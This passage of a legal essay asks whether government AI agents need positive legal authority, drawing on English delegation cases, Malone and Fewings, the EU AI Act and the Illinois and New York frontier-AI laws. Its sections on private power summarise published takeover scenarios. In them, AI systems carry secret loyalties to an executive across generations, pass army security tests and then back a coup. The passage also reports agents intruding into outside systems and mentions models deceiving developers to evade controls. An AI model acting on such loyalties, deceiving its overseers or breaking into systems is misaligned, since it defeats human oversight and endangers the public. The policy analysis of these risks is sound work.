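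A more basic objection applies to any use of probabilities. COHUBICOL's *Conclusions* describes law as a practice of argument, not an application of logic or statistics, and raises concerns about technologies that reduce legal decisions to either. A person whom the police have profiled can dispute their reading of a statute, but she can do little with the information that an agent was 83% confident. The agent's confidence also doesn't create legal authority. If a court later finds that no rule covered the profile, the police acted unlawfully even if their agent had been 99% sure.

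I think this objection limits the use of a threshold but does not make it useless. An agent can use a threshold to decide when to stop and ask someone, much as a junior official asks a lawyer when she feels unsure. Meeting the threshold cannot justify the act, because the agent would also have to name the rule and explain why it applied. Lawfare's *Proceedings* likewise argues that predicting a court's decision is not enough, because explanation has a crucial role in the legal system. It describes work with argument graphs, which represent each step of a legal argument symbolically so that others can check it. Researchers have already used these graphs to analyse American trade-secret law and the ownership of wild animals.

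### Why the whole task needs checking

To profile the people at the meeting, an agent might buy the data, select the phones, trace each phone to a home address, match the address to a name, search public records, store the results and send them to a detective. Suppose the task takes ten such steps, each with an independent 95% chance of having legal authority. The chance that all ten have authority is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. An agent that checked each step separately against the 80% threshold would approve every step and complete the task, even though the task as a whole falls below the threshold. Each step would need a chance of about 97.8% for the whole task to reach 80%.

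The steps in a real task are rarely independent. If all ten rest on the same section of the same statute, they are probably either all lawful or all unlawful, and the chance for the whole task is close to 95%. If each step has its own possible flaw and no two flaws can occur together, the chance is only 50%. To work out the figure for the whole task, the agent therefore needs to know which steps depend on the same legal basis, as well as the figure for each step.

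Even certainty that each step is authorised might not be enough, because whether a power is being used for its proper purpose depends on the whole task. A police force may have clear authority to buy commercial data, look up addresses and keep records, but no authority to find out who goes to political meetings. An official who wanted that information could also divide the work among several agents, none of which would have enough information to identify the overall task. A person or system has to check the legal basis of the whole task when the official assigns it, and again if the plan changes.

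### Exercising a power through a machine

Even if a statute clearly allowed a chief constable to compile the profile, his agent would still need to establish that the law allowed him to use the power through a machine. Solicitors Journal's *AI and public law* says English law starts from the rule that the person given a power by law must make the decision, unless the law allows delegation. It warns that public authorities run a legal risk if a computer appears to have taken the decision.

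The most important qualification comes from *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943). During the Second World War, a senior civil servant requisitioned a food company's factory on the government's behalf. The company objected that the people who legally held the power had never considered the matter themselves. The Court of Appeal rejected the objection. It said that ministers have far too many functions to perform in person, so their officials may act for them, and the minister answers to Parliament for what the officials do.

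Lawyers disagree about how to describe this arrangement. Illingworth, in *Medieval institutions*, says it involves no delegation, because the official acts as the minister's *alter ego* and the official's decision is constitutionally the minister's own. On that account, the usual conditions for delegation, such as close control over the person who decides, do not apply. Parpworth (2020), in *Held to account*, calls it an implied delegation to a subordinate. The difference matters for AI agents. Software holds no office, so it is difficult to regard it as a minister's *alter ego*. If Parliament impliedly permits delegation, the question is what Parliament intended, and it can hardly have intended anything about AI agents in a statute from the 1970s.

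*Carltona* has limits even when a human makes the decision. Parpworth discusses Gerry Adams, the Irish republican politician, whom the British government detained without trial in the 1970s under an order made by a junior minister. The UK Supreme Court decided in 2020 that the detention had been unlawful because the legislation required the secretary of state to consider the order personally. If a junior minister could not make that decision for the secretary of state, an AI agent presumably could not either. The agent would have to check whether each statute reserves the decision to a particular person.

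Butler, in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, is concerned that the English rules on delegation may be too lenient. They were ostensibly meant to keep discretion with the proper decision-maker, who could then answer for it politically, but they now allow a great deal of delegation within the administration. Butler questions whether they are still suitable for algorithms. If they are not, departments could hand their powers to machines without Parliament having considered whether they should.

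The Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) raises the further problem that a machine's output may not count as a decision. The tax office sent a taxpayer a letter that a computer had generated from a template after an official entered some details. The letter appeared to accept a lump sum in settlement of his tax debt and the interest on it. He paid the sum, but the office later pursued him for the interest. According to Blycha and colleagues, a majority of the Full Federal Court held, with one judge dissenting, that the letter did not record a decision, because a decision requires an authorised officer to reach a conclusion through a mental process.

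The ruling in *Pintarich* supports the requirement that the law allow a public body to exercise its power through the agent in question. Without that permission, an agent could find the correct statute, satisfy all its conditions and still produce a letter with no legal effect. But the taxpayer lost for this reason even though he had relied on an official letter, and the government benefited because nobody had thought about what the letter said. A requirement of authority does not always protect citizens from the state, and if governments use agents to write to millions of people, they will need some rule that lets people rely on the letters.

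Private law is less strict about automation. Blycha and colleagues cite an Australian statute under which a contract made by automated systems is not invalid merely because no person reviewed each of their actions. Legislatures can pass similar provisions for government. Australia's Migration Act lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions and treats the results as the minister's own. Such a provision would settle the question of delegation for an AI agent whose task fell within the arrangement.

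Where no such provision exists, the agent could prepare a decision and an officer could make it. Canada's directive on automated decision-making requires a human to make the final decision where systems have the greatest potential impact. But as Blycha and colleagues note, agents act too quickly and too often for any official to review each act. An officer who approves a thousand tax demands in an afternoon has probably not reached a conclusion about any of them. On the reasoning in *Pintarich*, her approval might have no more legal effect than the template letter did.

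The case for requiring express statutory permission is stronger when officials leave more choices to the machine. Sales (2025), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, uses the term "automated decision-making" for anything from a computerised decision tree to AI. With a decision tree, officials have settled in advance what will happen at every branch, so it is reasonable to say that they made the decision. They decide much less when an AI agent plans its own steps.

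### Laws that authorise injustice

A legislature can authorise terrible things, and an agent that acted whenever it had authority would then do them. A reader of O'Keefe's early blog post *Law-Following AI 3* commented that a law-following AI would have handed Jews over to the Nazis in the 1940s and turned in escaped slaves in an earlier period. O'Keefe agreed that the problem was tricky and needed more analysis, particularly in light of existing work on when breaking the law is morally permissible.

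In one respect, requiring authority does not make this problem worse. Public bodies must avoid prohibited acts and also meet further conditions, so an agent that follows their rule will never do anything that an agent checking only for prohibitions would refuse to do. The agent that requires authority may do less harm, because it will also refuse abuses that no law has authorised. Many abuses are of this kind, including Halifax's warrant and the forged note that led to the prisoner losing his sight in O'Keefe and colleagues' example.

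The extra conditions rule out one kind of good act, mercy without legal authority. In 1940 Chiune Sugihara, a Japanese consul in Lithuania, issued transit visas to thousands of Jewish refugees against the instructions of his foreign ministry. An AI agent in his post that needed positive authority for each visa would have refused them. Adjusting the probability threshold would not remove this drawback of the stricter rule.

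Courts have some ways to limit what a legislature authorises. A constitution may prohibit an act, in which case the agent must refuse it even if a statute permits it. Some common-law systems also have what Craig describes as a distinct principle of legality, which concerns how courts interpret legislation that infringes fundamental rights. In England, under this principle, general or ambiguous words cannot override such a right. An agent that applied it would not treat a general power to collect information as authority to profile people at a political meeting. It would need a statute that clearly permitted the profiling, which few legislatures would be eager to pass.

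Some legislatures would pass it, however. The Nuremberg Laws and the American Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 were explicit. For such cases, defenders of the stricter rule must explain why an agent should follow the law and not the agent's designers' idea of morality. Lawfare's *Proceedings* concedes that the law is not a complete guide to moral behaviour, but argues that democratically enacted laws are a much more legitimate source of constraints than moral principles from outside the law. Law also has established ways of settling disagreements about what it requires. These are good reasons to prefer law in a working democracy, where the alternative might be letting a software company decide which statutes a welfare office may carry out. They have little force in a dictatorship, whose laws lack democratic legitimacy.

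One could soften the rule by treating legal authority as necessary but not always sufficient for an agent to act. Statutes often permit an act without commanding it, and an official with discretion may decline to use a power she has. A government could likewise let its AI agents refuse a few very grave acts, such as rounding people up because of their ethnicity, even when a statute authorizes them. A human officer would then have to carry out the act, and could refuse. Such an exception would give whoever wrote it some power over public policy, so the legislature should write it, in public and in narrow terms. A regime that wanted to use AI agents for persecution could still easily remove the exception by changing the software when it changed the law.

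## The case for equal duties on powerful private users

People profiled at a public meeting may not care much whether the police or a political consultancy profiled them. Either way, somebody has a file on them, and the consultancy might use its file to get them sacked. If the duties on government agents are meant to protect people from power, they should arguably depend on how much power a user has, not on whether the user is a public body.

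Equal duties could mean that a powerful company's agents must refuse to do anything illegal, and that the company must prove they will refuse before using them. Equal duties could also mean that the agents need positive legal authority for what they do. Most arguments based on private power support only the duty to refuse illegal acts, though one scenario about AI companies gives some support to a limited authority requirement.

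### Companies that make and enforce rules

The idea that private power needs some of the restraints of public law is older than AI agents. Scholars of "digital constitutionalism" apply constitutional values, such as openness and fair procedure, to technology companies. Nicolas Suzor's *Digital Constitutionalism* (2018) compared the terms of service of 14 major online platforms with the values of the rule of law and found that the platforms did poorly. It examined whether users had really consented to the rules, whether the rules were clear and reasonably stable, and whether the platforms enforced them fairly and equally. Contract law lets a platform reserve very wide discretion over its users, so a trader who loses the account her business depends on may never get a reason or a hearing.

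In *The Rise of Digital Constitutionalism in the European Union*, Giovanni De Gregorio (2021) describes how European law came to treat this as a constitutional problem. At first the EU left online companies largely free, to encourage a new market. Its courts then began to protect fundamental rights against them, and legislation followed. De Gregorio distinguishes powers that public authorities have handed to platforms from powers that platforms have built up themselves. In 2014, for example, the EU's Court of Justice left Google to make the first decision on whether to remove links about a person from its search results. Platforms' power to set rules about lawful speech is of the second kind, because it comes from owning a widely used service rather than from any public authority.

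EU law already sets stricter rules for more powerful private companies in one field, online services. Under the Digital Services Act (2022), duties increase with a service's size. Any service that hosts users' posts must give reasons when it removes one. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks it creates for fundamental rights and pay for an independent audit every year.

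AI agents strengthen part of this argument. A platform can at least reply that its users agreed to its terms and may leave, but the people at the public meeting never agreed to anything with the consultancy and can't leave its database. But Suzor's values require publishing rules, applying them consistently and dealing fairly with complaints, and a company can do all of this without a statute that permits its activities. His work is therefore a good basis for giving people reasons and appeals when a powerful company's agent harms them, but a much weaker one for making that agent look for legal authority before it acts.

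### How a company could take over a state

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider private power on a much larger scale. They ask how a small group, or even one person, could seize a state with AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. They think the people most likely to do it are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of projects building the most capable AI systems, including chief executives of AI companies.

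A private party could seize power through robots that the state buys. In one scenario, a chief executive replaces his company's researchers with AI systems that obey only him. He orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him too, and each generation then builds the same loyalty into its successor. The army eventually buys robots designed by these systems. The robots pass its security tests but later obey the executive when he orders a coup. No other human needs to know about the plan.

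In another scenario, which doesn't depend on sales to the army, the company automates AI research and then most other work, raises trillions of dollars, and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive has his robots manufacture tiny drones to neutralise key officials. A coup may not need a large force. Davidson and colleagues cite the 1967 coup in Dahomey (now Benin), in which 60 soldiers deposed the president.

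A government could take legal action against such a company, but Davidson and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. Antitrust lawsuits often take years. American law allows a monopoly that has not behaved anti-competitively, and an executive could hide his company's size behind subsidiaries and allies' firms. Davidson also estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the four months after AI fully automates AI research. If that happened, the company could be far more powerful by the time the case came to trial.

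These are scenarios, and they assume AI far more capable than anything available in April 2025, when they were written. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many executives would want to seize power, and they say secret loyalties become dangerous only once institutions such as governments and armies deploy the systems. That might seem a reason to test government agents but not private ones.

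Davidson and colleagues give a good reason why this would not be enough. A company with a large technological lead may be the only one with the expertise to examine its own systems, and the secret loyalty may exist long before the army starts buying them. The test that O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose for government agents could then come too late. Somebody would also have to inspect the systems the company uses internally to build its products. So even someone who worried only about the abuse of state power would have a reason to put duties on the state's private suppliers.

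In 2026, AI agents run by private laboratories entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission. These intrusions show that agents without a public role can do things that would normally be crimes if a person did them, and that companies with great expertise in AI can fail to control their own agents. The laboratories did not order the intrusions, so they are not evidence that executives use agents to gain power. Nor do they show that private agents break the law more often than government ones, since there is no comparable record for government agents.

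### When obeying the law is not enough

In another scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a leading AI company creates a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers also want ethical constraints, but the managers successfully argue that these would harm productivity. The system therefore carries out unethical but legal instructions, which could include building secret loyalties into its successors.

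The company in this scenario is using its residual liberty. If no law forbids it from building a hidden loyalty into its internal systems, an AI agent that checks only for prohibitions will help. A government agent that needed positive legal authority would refuse, because no ordinary statute permits an official to make public software loyal to himself. Selling such a system to an army without disclosing the loyalty would probably be fraud, but by then the company would already have built it.

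The simplest solution is for the legislature to make it a crime to build secret loyalties into AI systems, so that law-following agents would have a prohibition to obey. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies adopt a similar rule, so that systems doing AI research refuse to insert secret loyalties or to help anyone get around security.

A different solution, closer to the authority requirement, can be drawn from company law. An agent that works for a company should be loyal to the company, not to whoever runs it, and an executive's powers normally come from the board. Before an agent changes the loyalties of future systems, a rule could require it to find a recorded board decision allowing the change. This would be much less burdensome than requiring legal authority for everything, because it would apply to one dangerous activity at a handful of firms. It would not help if the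 chief executive also controlled the board.

Some threats would remain even if every agent obeyed the law. Davidson and colleagues mention an AI company that keeps a monopoly, grows faster than the rest of the economy, and buys up resources until it is in effect the government. They don't say how plausible this is. The company might never break a law or use violence, so its agents could pass any law-following test. Tax, competition and ownership laws would have to deal with it.

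### Lawsuits, prosecution and private freedom

Defenders of the public-private distinction can reply that private wrongdoers can face lawsuits and arrest without the immunities that weaken remedies against government. This is a strong reply for most private users. A landlord whose AI agent breaks into his tenants' email has to answer to ordinary courts and a police force much stronger than he is.

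The reply holds only if the state can overpower the wrongdoer and a remedy after the harm is soon enough. Both conditions become less likely as the private user grows richer and better at hiding what its agents do. Neither is met in the case of the company with the drones, because its chief executive would be about to abolish the courts and would have little reason to fear them.

Private freedom also has value in itself. A woman may look into a minister's finances or start a political party without giving anybody a reason. If her agent needed positive authority, she would in effect have to wait for the legislature to permit each new use. Requiring only that agents be tested before use would restrict her less, but a government that approves agents could also refuse approval to its critics. Those critics may need capable agents more than most people do. A newspaper might use them to analyse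 leaked records, and a defence lawyer might need them to keep up with AI prosecutors.

Davidson and colleagues think it is dangerous for AI to be concentrated in a few hands, and they recommend sharing powerful capabilities among several independent groups. Rules that drove smaller developers out of business could therefore increase the risk of a coup. Merging the leading companies into one government project could also increase that risk, and Davidson and colleagues think governments should avoid such a merger unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

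However, these points about freedom apply mostly to people. The law gives companies their freedom, and the main reason to do so is that people benefit. If a law makes an AI company with billions in revenue document how its agents behave, it is hard to see how anyone's conscience or private life would suffer. Its owners would lose some money and secrecy, as the owners of banks and airlines already do.

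The case for leaving private users alone is therefore strongest for ordinary people and weakest for the largest companies, which suggests that stricter duties should begin at some threshold of power. But power is much harder to measure than public status. A court can usually tell whether a prison belongs to the state, although contractors complicate matters. Ranking a bank, a private military company and a man with ten thousand AI agents by power would be much harder.

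If the aim is to prevent harm that courts cannot undo, it would be sensible to base a user's duties on how much damage he could do before anyone stopped him. That depends on how many agents he controls, what they can access, and whether they have the usual safeguards. AI companies would rank high on this measure. O'Keefe and colleagues note that leading companies already instruct their agents to follow the law. But instructions given to commercial products do not restrain an executive who uses a different version. Some employees of AI companies use "helpful-only" models, which have few safety guardrails, and Davidson and colleagues warn that a chief executive could demand unrestricted access without monitoring.

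### What lawmakers have done

Legislators and officials have begun to choose whether the rules for AI users should depend on their legal status or their power. The EU's AI Act (2024) covers both public and private bodies but has special rules for some public ones. In 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened for signature a treaty called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, issued memorandum M-25-21 in 2025 to govern how federal agencies use AI.

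Two American states have focused on private developers. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* apply to companies that train frontier models, which both acts define as broadly trained, general-purpose models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The table shows the position as of October 2026.

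| Law or policy | Who it binds | Duty | Exemptions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: social scoring | Public and private bodies | Do not score people on their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unrelated or disproportionate bad treatment | Systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes | Applies since 2 February 2025 |
| EU AI Act: live biometric identification | Police and those acting for them | Do not use it in public places for law enforcement | Searches for certain victims, serious threats and suspects of listed crimes, under national law and with prior approval; national security | Applies since 2 February 2025 |
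| EU AI Act: fundamental rights impact assessment | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers | Assess the effect on people's rights before using a high-risk system | Critical infrastructure; national security | Starts on 2 December 2027, after a 2026 amendment delayed it |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | Apply it to public authorities and their contractors; address the risks from other private actors | National security, at each state's choice; national defence; some research | Open for signature since September 2024; needs five ratifications to take effect, three of them from member states |
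| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | US federal agencies | Test, assess and monitor "high-impact" AI, with human oversight and appeals | National security systems, some pilot projects, written waivers | Issued in April 2025, with a year for agencies to comply |
| Illinois SB 315 | Private frontier developers, mainly large ones | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents, pay for a yearly audit | Governments; risks from lawful federal activity | Starts on 1 January 2027, with the framework and audits from 2028 |
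| New York RAISE Act | Private frontier developers, mainly large ones | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | As in Illinois, plus academic research and a research consortium called Empire AI | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the EU AI Act would have banned social scoring only by public authorities and those acting on their behalf. Two months later, the EU's data protection authorities objected that private companies, such as social media and cloud providers, could also hold vast amounts of personal data and use it to score people. The final Act no longer limits the ban to public authorities. A letting company that rejected tenants because of a score based on their unrelated social life could now break the same rule as a welfare office.

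The Act kept that distinction for live facial recognition, in which software compares the faces in a camera feed with a database. Police may use it in public places only for a few listed purposes, such as finding an abducted child or preventing a terrorist attack. They also need a national law that allows it and, except in urgent cases, advance approval from a court or an independent authority. This requirement for a national law is a reservation of law, and if a member state passes no such law, its police may not rely on the exceptions. The ban does not cover a supermarket that watches for shoplifters, although EU data protection law tightly restricts the supermarket's use of customers' faces.

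Under the Act, the duty to carry out an impact assessment depends on what a decision does to people as well as on who makes it. A bank that uses AI to judge creditworthiness must do one, and so must an insurer that uses AI to price life or health cover. These companies can't jail anyone, but a bank's refusal may keep a family from buying a home. The drafters evidently thought some private decisions were serious enough to treat like public ones.

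A company that engages in a banned practice risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined. This more lenient treatment of the state supports the argument that government AI agents need stronger checks in advance.

The AI Act also imposes duties that grow with a model's capabilities. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the model's provider must then assess and reduce those risks. Public authorities can be providers too, so in principle a ministry that put such a model on the market would have the same duties as a company. People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes are exempt from the Act's duties on users. Together, these rules come fairly close to matching strictness to power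 while leaving private individuals their ordinary freedom.

The Council of Europe's treaty is less strict about companies. A state that ratifies it must apply it to public authorities and to private actors working for them. For all other private actors, the state need only address the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It may apply the treaty's principles to them or take other appropriate measures, and it must declare its choice. This gives governments considerable room to leave companies to ordinary law.

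OMB's memorandum M-25-21 covers federal agencies' own use of AI. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" systems, whose outputs are a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Even for these systems, an agency's own chief AI officer may waive a safeguard in writing if the safeguard would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. OMB can replace the memorandum without asking Congress, as it did when M-25-21 replaced a 2024 memorandum. None of the minimum practices in M-25-21 requires an agency to check whether an AI agent would refuse an illegal order.

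### Exemptions for security work

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an intelligence agency, a private contractor or any other body. The treaty excludes national defence altogether. It also lets states exclude activities that protect their national security, though these must still respect international human rights law. M-25-21 does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system.

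Lawmakers' general rules on AI impose extra duties on welfare offices but exempt military and intelligence agencies, the ones most able to help with a coup. If stricter duties on government rested on its coercive power, one would expect them to be strictest for those agencies. Lawmakers may have had good reasons for the exemptions, such as secrecy, separate military rules, and, in the EU's case, the fact that national security is mainly the member states' responsibility. But the rules are not proof that legislators accept the argument from coercion.

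### Laws that bind only private developers

Illinois and New York did almost the reverse of what OMB did. Both Acts apply to a "person" who trains a frontier model, and their definitions of "person" cover companies and other nongovernmental bodies but not governments. An agency that trained its own frontier model would therefore have no duties under either Act. Both Acts also exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from the catastrophic risks that developers must manage. Because this exclusion covers only lawful activity, developers may still have to consider how a federal agency might use their models illegally.

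These Acts are weak evidence that legislators fear companies more than governments. American states have little constitutional power to regulate the federal government, and private companies build most of the leading models. A state legislature that wanted to act on frontier AI would have ended up regulating companies, whatever it thought about government power.

The Acts show that legislators can write duties that depend on size, but revenue is an imperfect measure of the danger that Davidson and colleagues describe. New York's law originally defined a large developer by computing power, but an amendment replaced this with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A laboratory that kept its best systems for internal use might sell very little and so escape the duties of a large developer. The Acts also regulate companies that train models,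 not those that use them. A billionaire who rented ten thousand agents from a large developer would have no new duties under either Act.

Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. They write the framework themselves, but they must follow it and publish a justification within 30 days if they change it materially. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months. These duties resemble what Suzor wanted from platforms, since the company has to publish its rules and follow them. The summaries also partly address the problem of exclusive access, because a company would find it harder to hide how capable its best systems were.

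Illinois requires an audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, including the duty to follow its own framework. But if that framework doesn't require agents to refuse illegal orders, the auditor need not test whether they do.

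The definition of catastrophic risk also fits AI henchmen badly. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. An agent that commits extortion while its owner watches and approves might not meet the last condition, because a human is overseeing it. An executive who secretly used agents to spy on legislators could also fall outside the definition, since spying need not injure anyone or damage property.

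Secret loyalties raise a similar problem. Both Acts require developers to report certain incidents in which a model deceives "the frontier developer" to get around its controls. If a chief executive has made the model loyal to himself, it is debatable whether the model is deceiving the developer or obeying it. Illinois also protects employees who report dangers, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous channel. Reports that accuse an officer of wrongdoing do not have to go to that officer. These protections could be valuable while humans still do the research, but they would be useless if the executive has replaced his staff with AI.

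The penalties are small for companies of this size. In either state, a large developer pays at most $1 million for a first violation and at most $3 million for a later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, those sums are 0.2% and 0.6% of that revenue, and the largest developers earn far more. New York's original limits were $10 million and $30 million, as Morrison Foerster note. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Neither Act lets victims sue for violations, though they keep any rights they have under other laws. Holmes's bad man would probably treat such a penalty as a business expense. The Acts do little to show that after-the-fact remedies are strong enough to make testing private agents unnecessary.

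Both Acts could also face federal opposition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". The firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the laws of California, New York and Illinois are similar enough to serve as a national standard in practice, because the companies operate in all three states. If the courts or Congress removed these laws, federal agencies would still have to follow M-25-21, while the federal review of new private models would remain voluntary. American rules would then depend much more than they do now on whether an organisation is public or private.

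## Whether public bodies need authority for everything they do

Lawyers agree that the police need legal authority to search a house, as *Entick v Carrington* settled, because entering a house without permission is a wrong. They disagree about whether public bodies also need authority for acts that a private person could lawfully do, such as banning a sport on their own land, filming a street or keeping a list of names. English judges have given opposite answers. If public bodies may do these things whenever no law forbids them, much of what a government's AI agent does at a computer needs no legal basis.

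### Telephone tapping and stag hunting

In 1977 the police charged James Malone, an antique dealer, with handling stolen goods. At his trial it emerged that an officer's notebook contained details of one of his telephone conversations, and the prosecution admitted that the Home Secretary had issued a warrant for a tap. Malone sued the head of the Metropolitan Police, in a case that the European Court of Human Rights' *Malone v. The United Kingdom* (1984) recounts in detail. He argued that tapping must be unlawful because no statute or rule of common law gave anyone power to do it.

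Sir Robert Megarry, the judge, asked instead whether the tapping had broken any law, and found that it had not. The Post Office, which then ran the telephone system, had made the recordings on its own premises, so nobody had trespassed. Malone did not own the words he spoke down the line. English law gave him no general right to privacy, and the Post Office owed him no duty to keep his calls confidential. The European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty the UK had ratified, was not part of English law. On that basis, Megarry rejected the argument about authority in one sentence, saying that tapping "can lawfully be done simply because there is nothing to make it unlawful".

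The Post Office had once reasoned the same way. Until 1937 it tapped telephones for the police without a warrant, on the view that any operator of telephones had the same power. The Home Secretary then began to issue warrants as a matter of policy, though no statute required it.

Megarry confined his decision to taps that the Post Office made under a warrant to help the police deal with crime, and he said the subject "cries out for legislation". The government refused to legislate. In April 1980 the Home Secretary explained that a statute would let the courts inquire into tapping, which would limit its use. A government with residual liberty may well prefer no law on a subject, because a law would limit what it can do and let judges enforce those limits.

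Malone took his case to the European Court of Human Rights and won. Article 8 of the Convention allows a state to interfere with private life and correspondence only "in accordance with the law". The court said that people must be able to find that law, and that it must be precise enough for them to foresee the consequences of their actions. English law on tapping failed this test. The court reached the same conclusion about records of the numbers a subscriber had dialled, which the Post Office could give to the police only because no law prohibited it.

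Leon Brittan, then Home Secretary, told the House of Commons that the Strasbourg court had accepted that tapping was lawful under English law (UK Parliament, *Telephone tapping*). He was right, and the ruling did not overturn Megarry's general proposition. But in 1985 Parliament passed the Interception of Communications Act, which made unauthorised tapping a crime and set conditions for warrants.

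*R v Somerset County Council, ex parte Fewings* concerned Over Stowey Customs Common, about 148 acres of council land where the Quantock Staghounds hunted red deer. In August 1993, councillors voted by 26 to 22 to ban hunting with hounds there, because most of them thought it cruel. A private landowner could have imposed the same ban for any reason or none. But the council's power over the land came from a statute about "the benefit, improvement or development of their area", and nobody had drawn the councillors' attention to it, according to The Independent's *Law Report* (1994).

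Mr Justice Laws quashed the council's hunting ban. Private people may do whatever the law does not prohibit, he said, but a public body's action "must be justified by positive law". On his account, a council has no rights that it enjoys for its own sake and exists only to carry out duties it owes to others. He therefore had to decide whether the statute let councillors ban hunting because they found it repellent. He held that it did not, although it might let them do so to manage the herd better.

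The Court of Appeal upheld this result in 1995 by two votes to one, on narrower grounds. Casemine's *R v. Somerset CC Ex p. Fewings (Quantock Staghounds)*, a summary of the appeal, explains that the council had behaved like a private landowner and not properly applied the statutory test. A similar ban might be lawful if the council asked whether it would benefit the area. Lord Justice Simon Brown dissented. He thought elected councillors could treat cruelty to animals as relevant to what benefits their area.

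*Fewings* and *Malone* can both be good law if *Fewings* applies only to bodies created by statute. On the usual view, a council has only the powers in its statutes, whereas the police and most central government departments were not created entirely by statute and might have some freedom to act beyond their statutory powers. The only appeal judge to endorse Laws's principle, Sir Thomas Bingham, referred to local authorities. In an honours dissertation at the University of Otago, *Is positive authorisation in law necessary for lawful public body action?*, Mortimer (2012) replies that Laws himself wrote about public bodies in general.

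Mortimer also shows that it is strange for a body's freedom to depend on its origin. A 1968 statute set up New Zealand's Ministry of Transport and listed its powers. Parliament repealed the statute in 1990, but the ministry continued. If *Malone* is right, the repeal gave the ministry's officials a freedom to act that they had not had the day before, though the public had just as much reason to want them restrained. Mortimer still concludes that *Malone* is the better rule, and finds that many more later cases in England and New Zealand follow it than reject it.

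### Departments with the freedom of a person

The usual explanation for a department's freedom is that the Crown is a legal person. A natural person can sign a lease, hire a cook and write letters without a statute, so the Crown can too, and departments act in its name. Lawyers call this the "third source" of government power, after statute and the prerogative. This third source makes the legality principle much less demanding than it sounds. Craig includes the common law among the grounds on which British officials may rely, and if the common law lets the Crown do anything a natural person may do, a department can nearly always cite a ground for its actions.

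Civil servants knew a version of this idea as the Ram doctrine, after Sir Granville Ram, the government's chief legislative draftsman. In a November 1945 memorandum about moving functions between ministers, he wrote that one must look at the statutes to see what a department "may not do". The memorandum was one lawyer's advice without the force of law, but the government relied on it for decades and did not publish it until 2003. Anthony Lester and Matthew Weait criticised it that year in the journal *Public Law*. In 2013 the House of Lords Constitution Committee concluded that the memorandum did not accurately describe the modern law and that people should stop using the phrase "Ram doctrine". A department today must also act fairly and rationally and respect Convention rights, which the Human Rights Act 1998 made enforceable in British courts.

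The doctrine's critics also worry about cases that don't involve leases, such as *R v Secretary of State for Health, ex parte C* (2000). A man challenged a list that the Department of Health kept of people whose suitability to work with children was in doubt. No statute authorised the list, but the Court of Appeal held that the department did not need one because a private person could keep such a list. Yet an entry on the department's list could do more damage to a career than the same entry on a private person's list.

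The UK Supreme Court returned to this question in *R (New College London Ltd) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013). Colleges that wanted to bring in foreign students needed a sponsor's licence from the Home Office, and two of them argued unsuccessfully that Parliament had not properly approved the rules for getting one. Lord Sumption, with whom most of the court agreed, held that the statutory power to run immigration control included lesser powers that the statute did not spell out, including a power to vet sponsors. He did not need to rely on the third source, and he doubted that the Crown should be compared with a natural person when it was governing people. He thought the comparison fitted better when the Crown was merely managing its affairs by making contracts, buying property or hiring staff.

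Lord Sumption also said that without specific statutory authority the Home Secretary could not adopt measures that were coercive or infringed people's legal rights. That gives some protection against a department that interprets its implied powers broadly, but less against a list, which coerces nobody and may not infringe any right the law has recognised so far.

Parliament has given English councils something close to the freedom that Laws said they lacked. Under the general power of competence in section 1 of the Localism Act 2011, a local authority may do anything that "individuals generally may do". A council may use this power whether or not doing so benefits its area, but it must still comply with existing statutory restrictions, act rationally and respect human rights. The power doesn't let a council levy a tax or enter a house by force, because an individual can do neither. New Zealand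 has given some statutory bodies a similar freedom, but Mortimer notes that they may use it only to perform their functions.

The general power of competence is positive authority, so a council that relies on it satisfies the legality principle. But the principle then constrains the council very little, because the power covers almost anything a private person may do. An AI agent working for an English council could truthfully cite section 1 before compiling a list of people at a public meeting, and those people would learn almost nothing from the citation about why they were listed. If designers want an authority check to restrain such an agent, they need to make it find a specific rule for anything intrusive, rather than accept any statute that covers the act.

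### Hidden cameras and a photograph

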